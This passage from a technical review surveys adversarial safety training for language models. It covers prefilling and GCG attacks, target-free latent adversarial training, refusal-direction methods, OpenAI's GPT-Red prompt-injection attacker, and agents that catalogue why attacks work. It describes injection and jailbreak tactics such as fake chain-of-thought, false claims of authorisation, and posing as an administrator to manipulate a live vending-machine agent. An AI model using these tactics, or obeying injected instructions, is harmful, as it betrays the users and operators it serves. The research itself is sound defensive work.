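Before using the phrase in an attack, a developer can measure its probability on harmless requests. If the model rarely uses it there, the developer can choose a string that the trained model does use, or switch to an objective without a target string, as Geisler and colleagues did when they attacked the circuit-breaker model.

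Prefilling also avoids the bias, because the attacker writes the opening and the model's probability of producing it no longer matters. On the original Llama 3, prefilling succeeded about two and a half times as often as GCG. After untargeted LAT, it succeeded about five times as often, at 37.5% against 7.6%. An attacker who can write the start of the response has more power than one who can only write the prompt, so the two rates do not measure the same risk. But GCG's rate fell by more than half while prefilling's fell by less than a quarter, so a developer who looked only at GCG would have overestimated the training's effect.

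## Latent adversarial training with no harmful answer specified

Sheshadri and colleagues found that training against an adversary optimized only to make refusals less likely protected the model less than training against one optimized to produce a specific harmful answer. But when the harmful answer is fixed, the model learns to resist only that answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed answer and searches jointly for 64 perturbations instead of one. The search rewards perturbations that change the model's activations strongly and in different ways.

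They argue that existing methods train models on harmful responses that are too similar. Each search builds one perturbation, which leads to one kind of harmful response to a given request. Real jailbreaks can make a model comply directly, or through role-play, hypothetical scenarios, computer code or other languages.

### The inner step

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a model's shallow layers mostly represent the meaning of the text, while decisions about how to respond form in deeper layers. They therefore perturb layer 10 and measure the effect at layer 20. In each round, the program:

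1. starts with eight harmful requests and 64 random directions, $v_1$ to $v_{64}$, each of length 1;
2. adds $\lambda v_k$ to the layer-10 activations at every token of each request, where $\lambda$ sets the strength;
3. records the shift $\Delta h(x, v_k)$, which is how far the layer-20 activations have moved from their normal values;
4. averages the shifts over the eight requests, which gives one average shift $c_k$ for each direction;
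5. adjusts all the directions to make the average shifts larger and more different from one another.

It repeats the last four steps ten times. The score that it tries to raise is the nuclear norm of a matrix whose columns are the average shifts:

$$\max_{v_1, \ldots, v_K} \lVert C \rVert_*, \qquad C = [c_1, \ldots, c_K], \qquad c_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta h(x_i, v_k)$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the columns extend, taken together, along each of several perpendicular axes. For two columns of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to each other, it is

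$$\lVert C \rVert_* = \sqrt{1 + \cos\theta} + \sqrt{1 - \cos\theta}$$

If the columns are identical, the norm is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If they are orthogonal (at right angles), it is 2. The search therefore gets a higher score for two different effects than for the same effect twice. Two exactly opposite shifts also score 1.41, the same as two identical ones, although they might lead to quite different responses.

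The norm also grows with the length of the columns. Two identical shifts of length 1.5 score 2.12, which is more than two orthogonal shifts of length 1, so the search can sometimes raise the score more by making the shifts longer than by making them more varied. The averaging favours directions that shift the activations for all the requests in the same way, because opposite shifts cancel out and add little to the score.

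This objective is connected to harm only through the choice of requests. It includes no harmful answer, no judge and no refusal to move away from. A model with safety training normally refuses these requests, so Chen and colleagues expect that a large and consistent change in its later activations will stop it from refusing. The same change could also produce nonsense, or a refusal in different words.

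*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes an earlier search for 32 vectors that, when added at an early layer of Qwen-14B-Chat, changed the model's later activations as much as possible. The search used a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. Most of the vectors only made the model rephrase its refusal, but two made it answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it give real instructions. Random vectors of the same size usually changed the wording at most.

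Mack and Turner kept their vectors different by making them orthogonal at the early layer, but this does not guarantee different behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) describes hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that all make a small Qwen model respond in code. The search looked for vectors with the same effect on later activations, and those it found were much larger than the original vector and stopped working when scaled down to its size. Such duplicates may therefore be rarer in an ordinary search. Chen and colleagues' objective also discourages them, because it measures differences at the later layer, where duplicates would cause nearly the same shift.

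### How often harm results

Chen and colleagues followed a search with 64 directions for ten steps and scored the model's responses with StrongREJECT. They counted a response as harmful if it scored above 0.3. They also calculated the effective rank of the matrix, which measures how evenly the shifts spread over different axes:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

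Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. With 64 directions, the effective rank ranges from 1, when all the shifts lie along one axis, to 64, when they spread evenly over 64 axes.

| Step | Harmful-output rate | Average StrongREJECT score | Effective rank | Semantic entropy of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.11 | 55.4 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.21 | 22.1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.56 | 39.5 | 0.60 |
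| 3 | 62% | 0.48 | 44.8 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.53 | 42.8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.54 | 40.0 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 70% | 0.54 | 41.1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 62% | 0.48 | 46.4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 72% | 0.53 | 42.1 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 67% | 0.52 | 42.3 | 0.70 |

The random directions at step 0 led to harmful responses 17% of the time. The rate rose to 72% after two updates, then stayed between 62% and 72%. About three in ten responses were still harmless, even with a low threshold for harm. Some responses just above the threshold may also have been incomplete or irrelevant, like most of those Beyer and colleagues found in that range.

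Variety in the activations did not indicate harm. The effective rank was highest at the start, when the directions did the least harm. In theory, a small step up the gradient of the nuclear norm adds the same amount to every nonzero singular value, which makes them proportionally more even. Singular values of 3 and 1, for example, give an effective rank of 1.6, and adding 1 to each raises it to 1.8. But the program can only adjust the directions at layer 10, and the layers between there and the measured activations transform their effects. At the first update, the shifts grew stronger and the effective rank fell from 55 to 22. From step 2 onwards, harm and variety tended to move in opposite directions, and steps 3 and 7 had the highest effective ranks and the lowest harmful-output rates.

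Even so, a rate of around 70% is high for a search that doesn't target harmful output. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues' adversary has less freedom than the untargeted one Sheshadri and colleagues tested. It has to use the same vector at every token of all eight requests, while the earlier adversary could build a separate perturbation for each request. A vector that affects eight refusals strongly and similarly may be more likely to act on something general, such as the model's tendency to refuse, than to scramble each response differently.

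On Qwen2.5-7B, raising the perturbation strength $\lambda$ from 5 to 15 made the responses both more harmful and more varied. Above 15, variety kept increasing but harmfulness fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less coherent responses. They used 15 for this model, but only 1.5 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared strengths by scoring responses with StrongREJECT, so a judge can still help in choosing the settings, although the search does not use one.

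### Semantic entropy as a measure of coverage

The last column of the table measures how many kinds of harmful response the directions bring out. To calculate semantic entropy, Chen and colleagues collect the responses to one request under all the directions. A clustering algorithm then groups the responses whose embeddings are similar. If a share $p_m$ of the responses falls into group $m$, the semantic entropy is

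$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all 64 responses fall into one group, 0.69 if they divide equally between two groups, and 1.39 if they divide equally among four. Paraphrases usually fall into the same group, so they do not raise it. Chen and colleagues calculate the entropy for each request separately and then average it, so differences between requests do not count as variety.

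The table includes only responses that scored above 0.3, because an incoherent set of responses could also have high entropy. Their entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.70. Part of the increase may come from having more harmful responses to compare, since a rate of 17% leaves only about 11 of the 64 responses to each request.

A semantic entropy of 0.70 is about what two equally common kinds of response would give. This is surprisingly low for 64 directions with an effective rank of 42. Many different changes at layer 20 may produce much the same response, or the clustering may be too coarse to separate responses that a person would call different.

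Chen and colleagues' examples include direct compliance, role-play, code and responses in other languages, all different ways of answering the same request. Because the requests come from a fixed list, the search widens the range of responses the model learns to avoid without looking for new subjects on which it might do harm.

### The outer step

After each search, the program trains the model for 20 steps with the directions in place. The training uses two losses:

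$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x, v_k)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, v_k)\big)\Big]$$

The first loss trains the model to give a refusal $y^+$ to harmful requests under every direction. The second penalises any difference, on harmless requests, between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the original model $P_0$ with no direction added. Both losses are computed with directions added to the trained model, so it cannot do well by refusing whenever its activations look unusual. Unlike targeted LAT, the method has no "away" loss, because it specifies no harmful answer to move away from.

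Chen and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from AdvBench and OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal that also includes toxic prompts. They removed any that also appeared in HarmBench, their source of test requests. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones.

Searching for the directions together saves time. Ten steps require ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, the same number targeted LAT needs to build a single perturbation. Chen and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per direction, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT. But the search needs about 64 times as much memory for activations, because each pass processes every direction.

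### Three other ways to build the adversary

Besides targeted LAT, Chen and colleagues compared their method with ReFAT, Deep-Refusal and DAT. The first two use a "refusal direction", which is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from an activation $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h)$$

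where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. A model with this part missing often complies with harmful requests.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while removing the refusal direction from its activations. They chose this perturbation because GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all moved the activations roughly opposite to that direction. When they restored the activations' usual value along it, the attacks mostly stopped working. ReFAT recalculates the direction every four training steps and needs no search or harmful answer.

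On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT lowered PAIR's average success rate from 29.9% to 11.5%, compared with 20.7% for the targeted LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. Targeted LAT did better against GCG, which had a success rate of 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for ReFAT. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked on the ReFAT model made it answer in Italian or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the direction from a wider range of instructions. These failures also support Chen and colleagues' argument that a single direction leaves a model unprepared for less common kinds of response.

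Deep-Refusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. They calculate the direction once before training because they found that updating it during training was unstable. Some of the training responses start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to refuse, so Deep-Refusal depends partly on harmful answers chosen in advance. Xie and colleagues report that it reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

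DAT keeps the harmful answer fixed and varies the prompt. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) give a diffusion language model an affirmative harmful answer, and it fills in 1,000 prompts that could have led to that answer, as in the Inpainting attack. They keep the 16 prompts that draw the most harmful responses from the model being trained, then train it on those prompts while an adversary perturbs the numerical representations of the prompts' tokens.

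### Results on three models

The first table gives average StrongREJECT scores for Qwen2.5-7B from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks by repeatedly mutating and selecting them, GPTFuzz generates variations on existing jailbreaks, and CodeChameleon hides a request inside an encrypted coding task. The last row shows how often the model refused harmless requests from OR-Bench.

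| | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Deep-Refusal | DAT | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.94 | 6.90 | 6.24 | 4.98 | 4.01 | 1.32 |
| TAP | 34.31 | 17.74 | 15.05 | 16.37 | 12.65 | 11.57 |
| AutoDAN | 38.81 | 6.92 | 4.47 | 5.50 | 6.61 | 2.18 |
| GPTFuzz | 25.68 | 7.55 | 6.81 | 5.34 | 6.71 | 1.79 |
| Few-shot | 18.27 | 5.78 | 4.83 | 5.02 | 5.57 | 1.67 |
| Multilingual | 15.78 | 6.42 | 5.88 | 5.61 | 6.03 | 3.66 |
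| CodeChameleon | 23.34 | 19.87 | 18.94 | 20.16 | 19.42 | 6.33 |
| Over-refusal | 5.58% | 21.51% | 16.72% | 18.09% | 15.35% | 12.48% |

Chen and colleagues' method had the lowest score against every attack. The difference was largest for CodeChameleon. The four other methods barely improved on the original model, while their method reduced the score to 6.33, compared with 19.87 for targeted LAT. They think this is because some of their directions made the model respond in code during training, but they did not test this by repeating the training without those directions.

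The advantage against TAP was much smaller, at 11.57 compared with 12.65 for DAT. TAP was also the most successful attack against R2D2, so its approach of adapting to the model's replies remains effective against several quite different defences.

The next table summarises the results for the other two models.

| | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Deep-Refusal | DAT | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
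| Llama 3 8B: CodeChameleon | 22.34 | 19.24 | 18.73 | 19.11 | 18.96 | 8.32 |
| Llama 3 8B: average of the other six attacks | 14.60 | 4.50 | 5.24 | 4.63 | 4.16 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3 8B: few-shot alone | 12.16 | 6.75 | 8.21 | 7.59 | 6.84 | 7.48 |
| Llama 3 8B: over-refusal | 9.97% | 38.44% | 29.87% | 32.33% | 27.43% | 19.52% |
| Mistral 7B: CodeChameleon | 25.87 | 22.81 | 22.34 | 21.96 | 21.41 | 8.88 |
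| Mistral 7B: average of the other six attacks | 54.99 | 11.06 | 10.42 | 10.27 | 9.20 | 4.69 |
| Mistral 7B: over-refusal | 1.21% | 4.67% | 3.63% | 3.92% | 3.33% | 4.15% |

On Mistral, the new method's average score on the other six attacks was about half of DAT's. On Llama 3, about three quarters of its total advantage over DAT came from CodeChameleon. The difference on the other six attacks was small, and the scores have no error margins. Few-shot attacks scored higher against the Llama 3 model trained with the new method (7.48) than against the ones trained with targeted LAT (6.75) or DAT (6.84).

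Every method increased over-refusal. The new method increased it least on Qwen and Llama 3, but still roughly doubled the rate. DAT, ReFAT and Deep-Refusal all had lower rates than the new method on Mistral. The over-refusal rates may be lower than they would be on an unrelated test, because the training included other harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Scores on tests of general ability changed little.

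The seven attacks do not include prefilling or Inpainting. Sheshadri and colleagues' untargeted training did worst against prefilling, which would be an especially informative test because the new method, like their untargeted version, never gives the adversary a harmful answer to produce. When Hu and colleagues tested five attacks on a Llama 3 model trained with targeted LAT, at least one, nearly always Inpainting, succeeded on 94% of harmful requests.

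### Separating variety from the missing answer

Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment on Qwen2.5-7B to find out why the method works. They compared four kinds of training:

- refusal training with no adversary;
- targeted LAT, with one direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer;
- the new method with 512 directions;
- the new method with the 64 most dissimilar of those directions.

Refusal training reached the lowest training loss but produced the least robust model. Targeted LAT produced a more robust model, and both versions of the new method did much better still. The 64 directions worked as well as all 512. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the variety of the directions, not their number, makes the model robust.

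The result shows that the other 448 directions added little, but without a run using 64 similar directions or 64 drawn at random, it doesn't show that the 64 worked because they were dissimilar. One of the two measures, the average loss on refusals under all 512 directions, also gives the new method an advantage because it had trained on some or all of those directions. The other measure, StrongREJECT, gave the same ranking.

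The step from targeted LAT to the new method is harder to interpret because it both increases the number of directions from one to 64 or more and removes the specified harmful answer.

| | One direction | 64 or more directions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer specified | Tested | Not tested |
| No harmful answer | Not tested | Tested |

The most useful missing run would use 64 directions, each aimed at a different harmful answer to the same request. The answers could include plain instructions, code, role-play and text in another language. If this run did as well as the new method, the benefit would come from variety, and leaving the answer open would only be a convenient way to get it. If it did clearly worse, leaving the answer open would itself help. The run could also do better, because every direction would aim at harm, whereas about three in ten responses in the untargeted search were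 harmless.

Other results give some idea of what to expect. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of directions in their method, robustness improved substantially between 16 and 64 and only slightly after that, so the number of directions matters even when none has a harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison is close to the left-hand column of the table, because both of their adversaries built a single set of perturbations for each request. Removing the harmful answer made their training less effective. Their untargeted adversary had a different objective, so this result does not exactly fill the empty cell, but it gives no reason to think that removing the answer helps by itself.

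DAT offers more direct evidence that variety in prompts can help when the answer is fixed. Hu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B with between 1 and 16 prompts for each harmful answer, keeping the number of training updates the same. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time against the model trained with one prompt per answer and 22% of the time against the model trained with sixteen. The rate at which the models answered harmless requests stayed about the same.

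Prompt quality also mattered. When Hu and colleagues used the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts instead of the 16 most effective, Inpainting's success rate was 61%, lower than with a single good prompt. Weak examples can teach a model little even when they are varied. This could also be true of the perturbations in Chen and colleagues' method that do not lead to harm, in which case filtering them out might improve the training.

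This evidence is only partial, because DAT varies the prompts that lead to a harmful answer but fixes the answers in advance. Inpainting also uses the same procedure that produced DAT's training prompts, so this test favours DAT. Without the perturbations to the token representations, Inpainting succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. With the perturbations, and still with fixed answers, at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 77% for the next best method.

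Sixteen prompts for the same ordinary answer may do little to prepare a model for CodeChameleon, an attack whose requests have to be answered in code. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen, DAT scored 19.42 against this attack, hardly better than the 19.87 for targeted LAT, although DAT did clearly better against GCG and TAP. A developer who knew about the attack could write harmful answers in code and use them as targets for the adversary. Chen and colleagues' search found responses in code without anyone having to think of them first, which would be useful even if a well-chosen set of target strings worked equally well.

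## OpenAI's GPT-Red: stated goals, free wording and large-scale training

Most of the safety training described so far used open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a fixed list of harmful requests. OpenAI has applied a target-free objective to its own commercial models on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 production models, and they call it the largest safety training run on record. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to test new models and generate attacks for training them.

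GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker sends the model a message meant to override higher-priority rules, such as the developer's. In an indirect one, the kind tested in *Claudini*, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, web page or file.

### A goal without a target string

For an indirect attack, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the attacked model to leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory. The attack and the attacked model's response can both use any wording, and success depends only on the outcome. Hayase and colleagues had argued for exact strings when the harm is a malicious command. But a model can leak the same file through many different commands, and a check on the outcome can reward all of them.

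Some of GPT-Red's attacks do specify the exact words the model should produce. In one published example, the goal was to compromise the security of a user's account, and GPT-Red pursued it by instructing the model to reproduce a sentence of bad advice word for word.

GPT-Red works under limits meant to match those of a real attacker. It can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it typically sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing. It can also test drafts on the attacked model a limited number of times. These tests often return the log-probabilities of the model's tokens, the same kind of information that GCG's loss uses. GPT-Red can use them to revise an attack, but its reward depends on the attack's outcome.

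### Three kinds of reward

| Attack | What counts as success | How the program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The model breaks a higher-priority rule | Code checks the response |
| Indirect prompt injection | The model does what the attacker's goal describes | A check specific to the task |
| Jailbreak | The model gives disallowed help | A rubric measures how close the response is to a maximally harmful answer |

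For direct injections, the rules include never revealing a PIN and always answering in a fixed format. An attack with a targeted goal must cause a particular violation, while one with an untargeted goal can cause any violation. "Untargeted" means almost the same here as in image classification, because the rules define which responses are wrong. In one example, the attacked model had to report the first car brand in a message, and the attack made it report the second. The mistake was harmless, but it showed that a message could change how the model applied its instructions.

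Checks written in code avoid disagreements between judges, but an attacker can still exploit them. One rule banned symbols and pictograms, so an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking code counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous edge cases like this as common tricks. Another attacker asked for such a deeply nested data structure that the model was likely to mismatch the brackets. In both cases, the code records a broken rule even though the model may have understood correctly whose instructions to follow.

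For indirect injections, the attacked model has to ignore the planted instructions and still complete its original task. A model that stopped working whenever it saw something suspicious would resist the attack but fail the task. This requirement discourages shortcuts like the one R2D2 may have learned, refusing any prompt that looked strange.

The jailbreak rubric gives partial credit, so an attacker can improve before the model fully complies. Targeted latent adversarial training also compares responses with a harmful answer, but it scores the exact tokens of that answer. Under the rubric, a response can count as equally harmful even if it is worded differently.

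### Filters for invalid attacks

An attacker with this much freedom could score well by changing things that no real attacker controls. Someone who owns a web page can edit its text, for example, but cannot change how the model's search tool works. The program therefore puts the attack in a place chosen beforehand. It may also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output. Language models and code check these conditions, and an invalid attack gets a reward of zero.

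Jailbreaks go through two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only require the model to change it superficially, such as by translating it. This rules out a form of the repetition strategy that Li and colleagues' investigators had learned. The other rejects attacks that do not resemble plausible conversations, which would presumably exclude most of GCG's suffixes, even though a real attacker could use them.

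An attack image that replaces part of a document must keep the facts needed for the user's task. Otherwise the attacker could make the model fail simply by removing information.

Wallace and colleagues judged the filters highly effective after inspecting attacks by hand. They give no error rate, so it is hard to tell how many invalid attacks still earned a reward.

### The self-play loop

GPT-Red trained at the same time as the models it attacked, which Wallace and colleagues call defenders. Each round of this self-play has seven steps:

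1. The program samples a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. The program discards the test runs and checks that the final attack is valid.
5. It inserts the attack into the task, and the defender continues from that point.
6. It scores whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed its task.
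7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Even an attacker model with no special training does better when it can test and revise its attacks. Wallace and colleagues gave one such model the same number of queries to use either as independent attempts or as a series of revisions. Revising produced a higher attack success rate, especially with many queries. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variations at once. In one case, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

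In a smaller experiment on direct injections, the attacker's success rate rose when the attacker found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the instructions and later used more complex attacks, including "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

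Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against an attacker that did not learn, both when it could test its attacks and when it could not. Defenders trained through self-play became robust faster and ended up more robust on held-out tests. This supports training the attacker along with the defender, but the experiment does not compare target-specified and target-free objectives, because none of the attackers had a target string.

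### Variety from changing opponents

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths reduced this mode collapse.

For example, suppose an attacker faces three defenders equally often, each with a different weakness, and an attack on one weakness never works on the other two. An attacker with one strategy succeeds a third of the time. An attacker that first works out which defender it is facing, then chooses its attack to match, can succeed every time. If there were only one defender, the second attacker's extra strategies would earn it no additional reward.

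Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red was adapting to each defender. Hong and colleagues had encouraged variety by adding a reward for unfamiliar prompts. GPT-Red was rewarded only for success, but it needed more than one approach to succeed against every defender.

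Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, give figures for a similar effect in a much smaller system. They trained an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn, all starting from the same Qwen3 model with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The attacker rewrites harmful requests, and its reward has three parts:

- a score for the responses of several attacked models, as classified by the evaluator;
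- a bonus if the rewritten prompt keeps the meaning of the original request;
- a penalty for resembling earlier successful attacks.

To find out what kept the attacks varied, the researchers removed the penalty, the training of the other two models, or both. The diversity score in the table is higher when the attacks share fewer words and meanings. The other columns show attack success rates on a weakly defended model, Nemotron Nano 8B, and on the more robust Llama 3.1 8B.

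| Attacker's training | Diversity | Nemotron Nano | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models train, with the penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| All three models train, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Only the attacker trains, with the penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Only the attacker trains, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The last attacker had the highest success rate on the weaker model but almost no variety. It kept repeating the same templates, which rarely worked on Llama 3.1. A developer who compared attackers only on the weaker model would have chosen this one, even though it was the worst at finding new failures. Training the opponents helped variety more than the penalty did, which is consistent with Wallace and colleagues' observation that attackers training alone were more likely to collapse.

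Tan and colleagues gave their defender a reward of −1 for a harmful response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful response. After ten rounds, the attack success rate on the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Scores on reasoning tests changed little. Rewarding helpful answers more than refusals may have kept the defender from refusing too often, but the reasoning tests do not measure over-refusal.

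Even after training, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator classified only 56.2% of test responses correctly and the 8-billion-parameter one 64.3%, compared with 98.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller attackers and defenders therefore learned from rewards that were often wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop can amplify such errors.

### GPT-Red against people and live systems

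Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. The scenarios and goals differed from those used to train it. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Some of this gap came from being able to test attacks before submitting them. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as people when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could try drafts on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

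In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 both attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks. They used the same tools and carried what they learned on each task over to the next. They progressed at about the same rate on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

A third test targeted a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live agent, using false information that made its message seem to come from an administrator. Its success depended partly on the simulation, which OpenAI describes as closely matching the real system.

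### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's prompt injections to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. To make the tests harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each domain (web search, for example) and the whole domain of agentic coding out of training.

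| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and held-out coding tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition scenarios | Attack success rate below 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | No real successes, and one response that the grader misclassified |

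The results in the first row give the most reason for caution. On the hardest of those tests, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked, though Wallace and colleagues say that noisy labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

The test that produced the rate below 4% was demanding in one respect, because GPT-Red could revise its attacks based on GPT-5.6's responses. However, that rate is an average over attempts, whereas the 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios with a successful attack, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the improvement. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with twenty tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. The test also left out the further safeguards that real deployments have.

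OpenAI reports an even lower failure rate, 0.05%, for GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Yet GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks, which are also direct injections but came from a run that specialised in them. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the strongest attacks a test includes.

GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. As with R2D2, a different attacker could find weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that GPT-Red misses. The human attacks are the most independent check, but people wrote them for earlier models, and they succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which left less room for improvement than GPT-Red's attacks did.

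GPT-Red had also finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6. In self-play, attackers recovered from a defender's improvements by continuing to learn, so a version of GPT-Red that trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often than the fixed version did.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red's attacks, since GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways and OpenAI had already used less capable versions of the attacker on several earlier releases. Isolating the effect of GPT-Red's attacks would require comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained the same way but without them. The smaller self-play experiment comes closest to this because it varied only the attacker.

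The study does not compare its approach with fixed-string training either. Wallace and colleagues call methods such as GCG "distinct and complementary" and note that these methods often need many queries and access to the model's weights. A direct comparison would give two attackers the same tasks and computation. One would be rewarded for making a particular harmful command more likely, and the other for any action that achieved the same goal. Developers could then train a defender on each set of attacks and test both defenders against both attackers.

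OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for over-refusal with purpose-built tasks, but it gives no figures for these tests.

GPT-Red's training focused less on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and multi-turn attacks than on prompt injections. OpenAI ran a separate search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for the release, and OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours for that search. It planned to continue automated red-teaming while the model was in use, and to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that people reported.

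### Recording why an attack worked

GPT-Red passes on its findings as training examples. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, instead use an AI agent to write down why attacks succeed. They attacked two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three language models. The goals came from three existing benchmarks, which supply a task, a harmful objective, a place to insert the attack and a way to judge the outcome. As with GPT-Red, the wording of the attack is not fixed.

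Before writing an attack, the research agent has to state a hypothesis about the weakness, the condition that makes the attack possible, and an observation that would disprove the hypothesis. It then runs the attack and compares the record of the attacked agent's actions with the hypothesis. An explanation enters the permanent collection only after at least three confirmations, including a successful attack, and only if

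$$\frac{\text{confirmations} + 1}{\text{conclusive tests} + 2} \geq 0.6$$

Three confirmations in four tests give 0.67, which is enough, but three in five give 0.57, which is too low. This makes it less likely that one lucky success is counted as a general weakness.

The research agent collected 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The largest contains attacks that falsely claim authorisation, and another contains attacks that split a harmful action into steps that each look harmless. False authorisation worked in 15 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, language model and coding agent, while fictional framing appeared in only two. The research agent therefore found several ways to reach the given goals, but the harms came from the benchmarks.

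Mao and colleagues tested whether the explanations were reusable by allowing one attack on each held-out task, with no further search. The table gives success rates averaged over both coding agents and all three language models. AutoRISE was the strongest of five earlier search methods overall.

| Benchmark | Agent Hacks Agents | AutoRISE | Benchmark's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 76.1% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
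| AgentDyn | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

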